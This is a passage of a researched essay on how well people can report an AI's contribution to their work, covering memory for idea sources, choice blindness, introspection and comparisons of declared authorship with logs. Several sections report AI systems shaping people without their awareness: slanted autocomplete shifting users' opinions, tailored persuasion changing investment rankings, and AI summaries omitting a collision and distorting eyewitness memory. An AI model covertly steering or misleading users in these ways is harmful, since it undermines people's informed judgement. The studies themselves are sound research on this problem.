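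In a full group, each treatment covered 12 ideas from other people and four of the student's own. On average, students claimed as their own 0.26 of the 12 ideas from others they had left alone, 0.50 of the 12 they had imagined, and about 1.36 of every 12 they had improved. They correctly recalled an average of 2.37 of their own four improved ideas, so more than a third of the improved ideas they listed as theirs (1.36 out of 3.73) had come from someone else. For ideas they had left alone, the share was about one in six. In a second experiment, in which students suggested changes to their university and city, the shares were about 41% for improved ideas and 27% for ideas left alone.

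According to the source monitoring explanation, improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one, so students who later search their memories for signs of effort find them and conclude that the idea was theirs. Perfect, Stark and their colleagues have tested several rival explanations. Students who only imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not claim more of them, so extra detail alone does not explain the error. Telling students that judges had rated an idea highly made no difference to the error, and neither did asking them to improve ideas for an older person's use instead of their own. The number of improvements did matter, and in one earlier study, students who improved ideas twice claimed up to 13 times as many of them as of untouched ideas.

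Editing an AI draft involves much the same work. The editor looks for a better word, adds a detail from the case and cuts a clause, which leaves traces of effort in memory. Unlike a colleague, the AI has no voice or handwriting to remember, and its suggestions already fit the task.

### Forty ideas, one week later

Zindulka and colleagues ran the most direct test with an AI. They recruited 184 adults in the US and UK through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Three-quarters of them used AI tools at least several times a week. In the first session, each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and wrote each idea as one to three keywords. They then wrote one sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas.

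A chatbot was available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so participants had it for both, for only the idea, for only the sentence, or for neither. When it was available, they had to copy their answer from it and could edit the pasted text only by deleting words. When it was not, the software blocked pasting and they had to type their answer.

About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence, and rated their confidence in both answers. The screen showed the sentence and the problem but not the original keywords.

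| Idea | Sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants did worst on ideas that they had got from the chatbot and then explained in their own sentence. They wrongly answered "on my own" 62% of the time. If they had forgotten the source and guessed without bias, they would have been wrong only about half the time. We would expect this from the improvement experiments, since writing the sentence gave participants a memory of effort.

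Participants were much better at remembering who wrote a sentence than who had the idea for it. They were right about four times in five even when the idea and the sentence came from different sources, and they did almost as well when the chatbot had supplied both as when it had supplied neither. One reason is that they could reread the sentence during the test. More than half said they used style, such as tone, grammar or British spelling, to help them decide.

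Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains much of this, because readers in other studies could tell AI text from human text only 50 to 55% of the time. That comparison may understate how much style helped these participants. Most of them used AI often, and the researchers note that people who rarely use AI are the worst at spotting its text. Participants also knew their own writing. Style would help less if the AI imitated its user's writing.

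### What "the idea was mine" is worth

The percentages in the table give the chance that a person correctly names the source, given what the true source was. An editor or judge needs to know the chance that a person's claim about the source is true, which also depends on how much the AI contributed.

Suppose that a consultant writes every sentence of a report but takes half of its ideas from an AI. Out of 100 ideas, 50 are the consultant's and 50 are the AI's. At the experiment's rates, a week later the consultant will claim 46 of the 50 that really were theirs (92.4%) and 31 of the 50 that came from the AI (62.3%). That makes 77 claims, of which 46 are true:

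0.924 / (0.924 + 0.623) ≈ 0.60

If the consultant and the AI each supplied half the ideas, the consultant's claim that "the idea was mine" is true about 60% of the time. Someone who simply assumed that every idea was the consultant's would be right 50% of the time, so the claim adds very little information. If the AI supplied 80% of the ideas, the claim is true only about 27% of the time. The same method works for the claim that "the idea came from the AI".

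| Share of ideas from the AI | "The idea was mine" is true | "The idea came from the AI" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 27% | 95% |

In this way of working, people are more reliable when they credit the AI with an idea than when they credit themselves. Saying that the AI supplied an idea multiplies the odds that it did by about five, while claiming the idea as one's own multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.5. Claims about wording are more reliable than claims about ideas. With the experiment's even mix of all four combinations, "I wrote this sentence" would be true about 85% of the time and "I had this idea" about 65%.

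These sums assume that the experiment's rates apply to the consultant, and that each idea is either the consultant's or the AI's. They also use a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant, but individuals varied.

The rates cover only sentences that participants recognised, because participants weren't asked about the source of the others. (The 89.2% in the last row of the results would be hard to explain otherwise, since participants recognised only 87.9% of those sentences.) Adjusting for recognition changes the 60% for the consultant by only a fraction of a point, because people recognised almost all the sentences they had written themselves (97.6% when the idea was theirs and 97.3% when it was not). The adjustment would matter more for text that the AI wrote, because people forgot more of it.

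The weakest assumption is that people would claim the AI's ideas at the same rate however many it supplied. Hollins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had contributed more of a group's ideas were more likely to claim other people's ideas as their own. A consultant who knows that the AI did most of the thinking would probably say "the AI" more often when unsure, and in that case 27% is too pessimistic. The experiment cannot test this because every participant used the chatbot for exactly half of the ideas.

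### Confidence, guessing and false memories

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. For ideas that came from the chatbot but that participants explained themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, although only 37.7% of their answers were right. Their confidence averaged 85 for work that was entirely their own.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.115 for the source of ideas and 0.218 for the source of sentences, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the chatbot's ideas that participants had put into their own sentences, it was slightly below zero. When participants estimated their scores at the end, they overrated themselves by an average of 12% on ideas and 6% on sentences.

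Some of the right answers were lucky guesses. To separate memory from luck, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model in which a person either recognises an item or does not, and if they do, either recalls its source or guesses. They estimated that people recalled the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. The figure for ideas fits the raw results reasonably well. Someone who recalls the source of 39% and guesses right on half of the rest would score about 70%, close to the 68% average of the four idea scores in the table.

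When participants had forgotten the source of an idea, they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time by the model's estimate, compared with 60% for sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a half-remembered idea resembles one's own thinking, whereas a fluent sentence may seem like a chatbot's work.

The model applies an average recall rate of 39% to every idea, regardless of who wrote the sentence. That rate is too high for the worst combination, where participants scored 37.7%, because people who recalled the source 39% of the time would score at least 39% even if all their guesses were wrong. The model also has no step for false memories, in which someone positively remembers the wrong source, so it counts them as wrong guesses. But people who know they are guessing do not usually rate their confidence at 80. At least some of these participants probably had a false memory of thinking of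 the idea, and urging such people to be honest or to think harder is unlikely to help.

### Errors in both directions

People also credited the AI with their own work. When participants had the idea and the chatbot supplied the sentence, they attributed the idea to the AI 36% of the time. They said that about a fifth of the sentences they had typed to explain a chatbot's idea were not their own.

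Hollins and colleagues found the same with human partners. Most earlier experiments had asked people only for their own ideas, so they could detect people claiming too much but not too little. When Hollins and colleagues also asked for the partner's ideas, people often included their own, and they did this more often than they claimed the partner's ideas as theirs. An earlier study by Perfect, Field and Jones suggests that which error is more common depends on whether people have improved the ideas. Participants gave away more ideas than they took when nobody had worked on the ideas further, but took more than they gave away after improving them.

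Zindulka's participants wrongly claimed about 15% of the chatbot's sentences and disowned about 15% of their own. With ideas, they claimed about 42% of the chatbot's and disowned about 22% of their own, though they had nothing obvious to gain from claiming an idea about ocean plastic. Some people are unwilling to credit an AI, but someone who writes up an AI's ideas and honestly reports what they remember would also make errors mostly in their own favour. An investigator who found this pattern in a lawyer's declarations would therefore not have good evidence that the lawyer was lying.

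### Would a professional do better?

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the Zindulka experiment or run a similar test on doctors, lawyers or programmers with their own work. Several features of the experiment make it an imperfect guide to what such a test would find.

The copying rule is one of them, because copying a phrase from a side panel feels different from typing it, and that difference is a clue to the source. People who accept suggestions inside a document would not have that clue and might do worse. The rule also makes some of the errors debatable. If a participant typed their own idea into the chatbot, copied back a tidier version and later said "on my own", the researchers would have counted that answer as wrong. Yet they changed the name of the condition from "AI" to "withAI" because participants and the chatbot created the content together. Some of the 62% of ideas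 that people wrongly claimed may therefore have been partly theirs, and the experiment does not show how many.

Low stakes probably matter less than one might think. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, offered people a financial incentive not to plagiarise and found that improving others' ideas still led them to claim more of those ideas as their own a week later. A reward can make people more careful, but it cannot help them recall information about an idea's source that they never stored.

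Advance warning might help more. Fewer than one in ten participants guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first, whereas a lawyer who knows that the judge requires a certificate can pay attention to the source while working, or take notes. Participants also had no notes or chat history to consult, and someone with those records could look up the answer instead of relying on memory.

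Expertise could make people better or worse at identifying which ideas came from the AI. Six participants said they found familiar topics easier, and one explained that the ocean plastic ideas were mostly their own "because I am very knowledgeable about that topic". This participant was inferring which ideas were theirs from what they could have thought of, which works only when the AI's suggestions are beyond the person. A specialist could have thought of nearly everything an AI drafts about a routine case, so the same reasoning would lead the specialist to claim nearly all of it.

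The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. A stronger model might offer more striking ideas that people remember as the AI's, or it might tailor its suggestions to users so well that they feel like the users' own. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

The effect of the delay is a bigger gap in the evidence. The University of Bayreuth writes in its press release, *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), that the chance of correctly recalling an idea as AI-generated "falls to 37.7%" after seven days. The researchers tested people only once, so the starting figure is unknown. Participants may have known the source well at the end of the first session, or they may already have been confused. The university also links the finding to the EU's labelling rules, but a publisher who decides on the label on the day of publication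 does not have to remember anything for a week. The finding is more relevant to the release's other example, students who have to describe their AI use after finishing their coursework, and to lawyers questioned by a court months after a filing.

People working with human partners confuse sources even after a short delay, and Hollins and colleagues found that a longer delay makes this worse. The closest evidence about AI at short delays comes from readers. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. After a short unrelated task, the participants recognised most of the statements. But in the researchers' model, participants who had forgotten the particular site had a zero chance of remembering that a statement came from an AI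 site, and only a 12% chance of remembering that it came from a human-written one. They could barely remember the particular site either, so they had probably paid no attention to sources of any kind. Someone who has just spent an hour working with a chatbot has far more information about the source, and would probably do better on the same day than after a week, though how much better is unknown.

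Memory for having checked something has been studied even less than memory for who produced it, although some findings suggest that it can fail too. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people consistently claimed to have performed actions that they had only watched someone else perform. A doctor might similarly remember opening a scan that they had only watched a colleague open.

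AI text can also change what people remember seeing. Sim, Eiger and Kohno used short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian, and 19 of their 20 summaries from two consumer AI systems left out the collision, according to *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026). *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that misleading summaries cut people's accuracy about what they had watched from 84% to 45%. A radiologist can reopen the image to check it again, but a police officer who signs an AI-drafted arrest report may have only a memory that the draft has already altered.

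Zindulka and colleagues' unseen sentences roughly measure how easily people remember work they never did. Participants said they remembered working on 18% of the unseen sentences about new problems. The figure was 39% for unseen sentences about problems they had worked on, even though each of these contained a proper name, which may have made it easier to reject. A radiologist who reads dozens of similar chest X-rays in a shift is in a comparable position when asked a week later whether they checked a particular one.

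## Experiments on noticing the AI's influence

A lawyer with perfect source memory would know which paragraphs of a brief came from a chatbot, but might not know whether the chatbot changed the argument. To claim "the judgement is mine" in the strong sense, the lawyer also has to know what led to the conclusion and whether it would have been different without the AI. The lawyer never made the decision alone, so memory can't show how it would have turned out, and the claim is partly an explanation of the lawyer's own thinking. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how far to trust such explanations.

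### Reasons people make up

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and often explain a choice by working out a plausible reason afterwards. In their best-known demonstration, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences between the stockings that did not exist.

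Petter Johansson and colleagues later found an effect they called choice blindness. Participants chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. People catch between a third and a half of the swaps when the choices are their moral and political opinions, but those who miss one will defend the opposite of what they had just said. The swaps can also have lasting effects. In other experiments that Wu cites, people went on to prefer the face they had been tricked into defending, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

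Wu tested whether people who judge AI output are choice-blind too. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair, as annotators do to help train language models. Four times per person, Wu displayed the rejected response as the one the participant had selected and asked them to explain the choice. Participants caught 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate" information.

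Some participants may have noticed the swap without objecting. Nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire at the end. They may have kept quiet out of politeness, or worked it out only when asked. Some participants also gave written reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen, which suggests that they retained some memory of the choice.

The task also made swaps easy to miss. The texts were unfamiliar, participants could not see the two responses together again, and many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing ratings only 56% of the time. A radiologist who has just decided that a lung is clear would be more likely to notice a report that contradicts that finding. But the result is still a warning for anyone who investigates signed work, because a signer who is shown an AI-assisted report and asked "why did you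 conclude this?" will probably have an answer, whether or not they ever reached that conclusion.

### Reasons people report well

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the older research underrated how well people can describe their own choices. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone chooses by weighing all the features of each option and adding them up. Many people take shortcuts, so their honest descriptions looked wrong to researchers who assumed they had used the full method. In the new experiments, only 40% of participants used it.

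In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed on nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices, using statistical models that allowed for shortcuts. The correlation between each person's stated and real weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

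About half of the participants in the studies of homes had an easy task, because they had decided by a single feature and only had to name it. Excluding such participants lowered the averages for homes a little, to 0.75 and 0.82, and lowered the average for films to 0.52. People were much less accurate about the shortcuts, and their reports of using one were only weakly related to whether they had used it.

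People could report their weights accurately without looking inward, by inferring them from the choices they saw themselves make. To test this, the researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, who apparently knew something that an outsider could not infer from the choices. The participants were also more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

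The stocking and rental-home findings are compatible. Position could sway people's choice of stockings without being one of their reasons, since nobody thinks a pair is better for lying on the right. The people choosing rental homes, by contrast, were reporting on features they had read on a screen and deliberately compared. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly says that someone can accurately describe what they considered and still be wrong about why they reached a conclusion. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which is mainly about whether language models can describe their own decisions, also treats the evidence on people as mixed, with some studies finding accurate reports and others not.

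AI advice can be one of the features a person weighs, or it can change how much weight they give the others. Suppose a loan officer sees an AI recommendation to decline an application. The officer can weigh it like any other feature and, on Morris and colleagues' evidence, may describe its weight fairly well. Now suppose the AI instead writes a summary of the file that opens with a missed payment and leaves ten years of steady employment to the last line. The officer may give the missed payment more weight as a result. Asked afterwards, the officer could report that weight perfectly without mentioning the AI. Morris and colleagues' method measures whether people know their weights, not whether they know where the weights came from.

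### Opinions that shift during writing

The largest experiments on unnoticed AI influence used autocomplete, which offers to finish a writer's sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, reported them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In an earlier, smaller experiment by Jakesch, described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the view it favored, and they were also more likely to say they held that view.

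The 2026 paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total, and Dolan (2026) describes their design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another used a word processor in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, kept suggesting phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised testing on a five-point scale, along with opinions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

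The people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Something about writing alongside the suggestions must have added to the effect.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions. Dolan and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* both report that these people's attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own remark to Dolan, that attitudes shifted "even including" them, is a little vaguer and could mean only that the average shift held when they were included. If the journalists are right, the AI changed these writers' opinions even though a log of their essays would contain no AI text and they could have truthfully signed a statement that every word was theirs.

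The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure change. They used the more advanced GPT-4, whose suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI again moved towards its side, unlike those of people who wrote without it.

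About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, so at most about a quarter can have recognised the bias. Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The influence itself may partly explain the answers about balance, since an argument sounds more balanced to someone who has come to agree with it.

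Some of the writers who denied being influenced may have been right. An average shift of half a point could come from half of the writers moving by one point each, or from one in eight moving from one end of the scale to the other. In the second case, most people who said "it didn't affect me" would have been right. Even with an opinion on record from weeks before, the researchers could not be sure what had moved a particular writer, because people's answers to the same question also drift for ordinary reasons. Comparing the writers with people who wrote without AI removes this drift from the average, but not from one person's score.

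### Why a warning did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started to write and told others about it right after they finished. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation and because most people in the first experiment had not noticed the bias.

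The experiments were not designed to test how the influence works, so they can't fully explain why the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci lists three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from what they have written, much as an outsider would. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily after people have spent time with them. In all three, the influence comes through the writing. A person who knows that the assistant is biased still sees its phrases on the screen and may still write a more one-sided essay. A debriefing comes only after the essay is finished. The team now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion to have any effect.

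It is also possible that people believed the warning but assumed that they personally had resisted the tool's influence. People who receive a general warning learn that the tool is biased in one direction, but they still have to guess how much it has influenced them.

This result counts against rules that rely on awareness. The EU's AI Act wants the people who oversee high-risk systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, and an employer could easily reduce that to a training slide and a checkbox. The participants who received a warning in this experiment could have truthfully ticked such a box. However, they were writing about contested political questions with an assistant that the researchers had deliberately slanted, and the researchers measured opinions only in the short term. A nurse checking a drafted discharge letter can compare it with the patient's chart, so a warning that the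 draft may contain errors at least gives the nurse a clear task.

Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, told Science News that he now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, because then "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". His notes also let him compare his final opinion with his initial one, which participants in the first experiment had no record of.

### Which source changed their minds

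In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared what people said about an AI with how their ratings had changed. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. At every stage, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales. The researchers measured a source's influence as the change in rating, in the direction the source favoured, right after it appeared.

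The summaries clearly affected ratings, moving them by about 0.6 points on average. Their effect was larger when they came before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the summaries and reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, usually putting the reviews first. Wang and colleagues then compared these rankings with the measured influence.

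| Outcome of the comparison | Likelihood of buying | Feeling about the product |
|---|---|---|
| The higher-ranked source had the larger influence | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| The AI summary had the larger influence, but the person ranked the reviews higher | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| The reviews had the larger influence, but the person ranked the AI summary higher | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate the influence of AI summaries. They call this analysis exploratory, meaning they had not planned it in advance. It also depends on treating "helpful" as if it meant "influential". A buyer might read a glowing AI summary of a camera and raise their rating from three to five, then read four glowing reviews and stay at five. By the researchers' measure, the reviews had no influence. But the reviews may have made the buyer confident, and ranking them as most helpful would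 then be truthful. This probably happened quite often, because reviews that agreed with the summary left the buyer's feeling about the product unchanged 43% of the time.

The two-thirds figure is about what participants would have achieved by always ranking the reviews above the summary. Wang and colleagues say that the summary had the larger influence in about 27 to 28% of cases, although their other percentages would allow up to about 39%, depending on how they treated ties. Always ranking the reviews higher would therefore have matched the measured influence in between 61% and 72% of cases, compared with about 67% for the participants' actual rankings. Those rankings did contain some information, since sources that people ranked higher tended to have influenced them more, but the correlations were only a little over 0.2.

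The errors were lopsided partly because participants ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, so they had few chances to give it too much credit. They were wrong about buying in 31% of the cases where they ranked the summary higher (4.8 out of 15.6) and 33% of those where they ranked the reviews higher (27.8 out of 84.4). Although the group as a whole gave the AI too little credit, a participant who put the reviews first was hardly more likely to be wrong than one who put the AI first.

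Participants described their general habits fairly accurately. One wrote "I listen to people over AI", and the group did tend to follow the reviews when they conflicted with the summary. Participants were less accurate about what had happened with a particular camera. Signed statements about AI nearly always concern a particular case, and a professional who answers from a general idea of how they work may describe their habits correctly but get the case wrong.

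### Influence that people did notice

In other experiments, people reported the AI's influence much more accurately. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the evidence supported several different rankings. Participants discussed their choice with an AI and then ranked the companies again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values.

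These participants noticed the tailoring. When asked whether the advice seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them, they gave an average rating of 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 among the others. They also reported feeling more influenced, and as a group they were right, since 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the people who received untailored arguments.

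However, they did not rate the tailored AI as more correct, more intelligent or more trustworthy. A direct question about influence detected the extra influence, but a questionnaire that asked only for opinions of the AI would have missed it. This matters for designing attestations, because the same person can answer "do you trust this tool?" and "did it change your answer?" quite differently.

Participants also had an advantage that most signers lack. They had entered a ranking before conversing with the AI, the conversation screen showed that ranking next to the AI's, and they had just entered a new one when the researchers asked about influence. They could notice the influence by comparing their two rankings, without any special insight into their own minds. A radiologist who opens an AI draft before looking at the image has no earlier answer of their own to compare with the final one.

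Noticing the tailoring did not stop it from working. It might have worked even better if people had not noticed, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not vary whether they noticed. People who report knowing that an AI was trying to persuade them may still have been persuaded.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found much the same with questions that have right answers. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

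| AI's record in the first four conversations | Students it won over in the fifth | Average rating for reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

Students' final ratings follow the same order as the AI's success, which is decent evidence that they had some idea how much they were relying on it. But the students in the bottom row had seen the AI get all four questions wrong and rated it unreliable, and it still persuaded most of them. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, since the students were unsure to begin with. A student in that group could sincerely have signed a statement saying "I don't consider this tool reliable" minutes after adopting its answer.

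They also needed to be told the right answers to judge the AI well. When the researchers withheld the answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Many professionals don't get such prompt feedback. The radiologists at Northwestern, for example, seldom had to correct a signed report, so they would rarely have learned from a correction that a draft had misled them.

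People's confidence in their answers is not a reliable sign of whether an AI has misled them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and gave some of them access to an AI that was almost always wrong. In an experiment with 812 people, those without AI who had no money at stake were 29.6% confident on average and answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9% and correct answers fell to 10%. Among people with AI, paying for right answers and fining for wrong ones raised accuracy to 17%, but average confidence was still 73.5%.

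These participants knew they had used the AI and were not hiding it. They had chosen to consult it on about five of the six questions, and the researchers never asked whether it had influenced them. The risk is that a signer who feels sure of a conclusion may take that confidence as evidence that they worked it out themselves. In this experiment, people felt surest when the AI had given them a wrong answer.

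### From a correlation to one signature

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each looked at eight factual claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI judged each claim true or false, and the participant chose between using its verdict and doing more research. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about the AI. Those who gave it higher scores had used its verdicts more often, and the correlation of 0.425 is one of the stronger results in support of self-reports.

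The questionnaire measured trust, though, not participants' estimates of how often they had followed the AI. Clicking "use AI prediction" is also a loose measure of the AI's influence. Participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the verdict, and most read the evidence behind it, so those who clicked may have reached the same conclusion independently.

The reported correlations between trust and use are also inconsistent. Warren and colleagues gave three groups of participants different explanations of the AI's verdicts, and they report that trust and use were *negatively* correlated in every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups hardly differed in how often they used the AI, and the researchers found no difference in trust between them, so the correlation can't turn clearly positive when the groups are combined. One set of signs is presumably a mistake. The text of the paper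 supports the positive one, since participants with little trust wrote about checking the evidence for themselves, but the overall figure deserves less weight than its three decimal places suggest.

Even if the correlation of 0.425 is right and does measure reported reliance, we could infer little from it about any one person. Squaring it gives 18%, which is the share of the variation in how often people used the AI that goes along with variation in their scores. The other 82% was unrelated to their scores.

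The correlation, *r*, can also be expressed as a probability. If both measures follow a bell curve and someone's answers put them in the less reliant half of the group, the chance that their behaviour puts them there too is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Correlation between report and behaviour | Chance that "I relied on it less than most" is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
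| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.425 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.425, more than a third of the people who said they relied on the AI less than most would be wrong. For nine in ten to be right, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, higher than the averages Morris and colleagues found for people describing how they chose a home.

People's reports of how much they relied on an AI could correlate perfectly with their actual reliance and still be false. If every doctor in a hospital followed the AI in 30 more cases out of 100 than they reported, the correlation would be 1, but every report would be 30 cases too low. A correlation measures whether people who report more reliance also rely more, while an attestation is a claim about an amount, or about whether something happened at all.

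Warren and colleagues' figure covers how often each person used the AI across eight claims, so it doesn't show whether people can tell when they used it on a particular claim. Someone who says "I mostly make up my own mind" might be right and still have accepted the AI's answer on the claim about tea bags. A patient who has received a wrong diagnosis wants to know whether the AI influenced the doctor's reading of one scan, and the doctor's habits are only weak evidence of that.

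Finally, the people in these experiments had little reason to lie, because they were anonymous and faced no lawsuit for following an AI. Their mistakes were therefore mostly honest. Professionals who sign for their work may have something to lose by admitting that they relied on a machine, so a correlation from an anonymous experiment probably overstates how accurate professionals' statements would be.

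Group figures are useful for other purposes. A hospital could survey its radiologists, find that those who report the most reliance also accept the most drafts unchanged, and use that to decide where to offer training or check more of the work. It would matter little to those decisions if a few radiologists misjudged themselves. But it could matter a great deal to a court deciding whether a draft misled one radiologist in one case, because individual errors don't average out there.

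## Studies comparing declared contribution with interaction logs

In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people had about a week to forget which ideas came from the chatbot. People who sign statements about their role often do so as soon as they finish the work, when forgetting should matter much less. Researchers can test such statements by asking people what share of a text is theirs and comparing the answers with what the system recorded minutes earlier. But in most of the studies closest to this test, researchers asked people how much they felt like the author, and a log of how much text someone copied can't show whether that feeling is correct.

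### Leaving the AI off the author line

In July 2022, before most publishers had rules on crediting AI, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York for *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023). They wrote one themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 postcard, choose another from three versions, and only accept the third as it was. They then posted all four on a blog-style website, where the upload form had an empty author field.

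Of the 30 participants, 23 left the AI out of the author field for the postcard they could not change at all, 23 for the one they edited, and 24 for the one they picked. Yet most of their answers about who each text should belong to leaned towards the AI.

Participants almost certainly knew who wrote a postcard they could not alter, even when they declared something else, so this "AI ghostwriter effect" is not evidence that people misjudge their contribution. It isn't clear evidence of deceit either, because some participants saw the AI as a tool and others pointed out that human ghostwriters also go without credit. About two days later, 13 of the 30 said that people should have to label texts made with AI. Only seven had named the AI on the unaltered postcard, so at least six of those 13 had not followed the rule they now favoured.

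The design of the form seems to have made a large difference. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 other people an AI-written postcard and a menu of possible authors, which included "AI" and "GPT-3" as well as the participant's own name. Seventy-one people (74%) named the AI, compared with 23% for the equivalent postcard in the first study. These participants also received a postcard supposedly written by a human called Sasha, which may have contributed to the rise by making them think about credit. Seventeen people left Sasha out, so some of the 25 who omitted the AI may have been treating it as they would a human ghostwriter.

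People who felt more strongly that the text belonged to the AI were only slightly more likely to credit it (a correlation of 0.24), so a missing credit doesn't show that the writer believed the work was their own. We also can't tell from holiday postcards how often people disclose AI use to journals or universities, which may ask about it directly.

### Group averages that fit the log

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's sense of authorship with a detailed interaction log. In the study, 302 people each had up to 30 minutes to write an essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a chat panel beside the text editor. Before each new prompt, participants rated how confident they were that they could complete the essay alone. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt like its author.

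To measure copying, the researchers removed from the AI's writing whatever restated the participant's own messages, then counted how many of the remaining three-word sequences appeared in the final essay. They also compared the meaning of the two texts to catch paraphrases.

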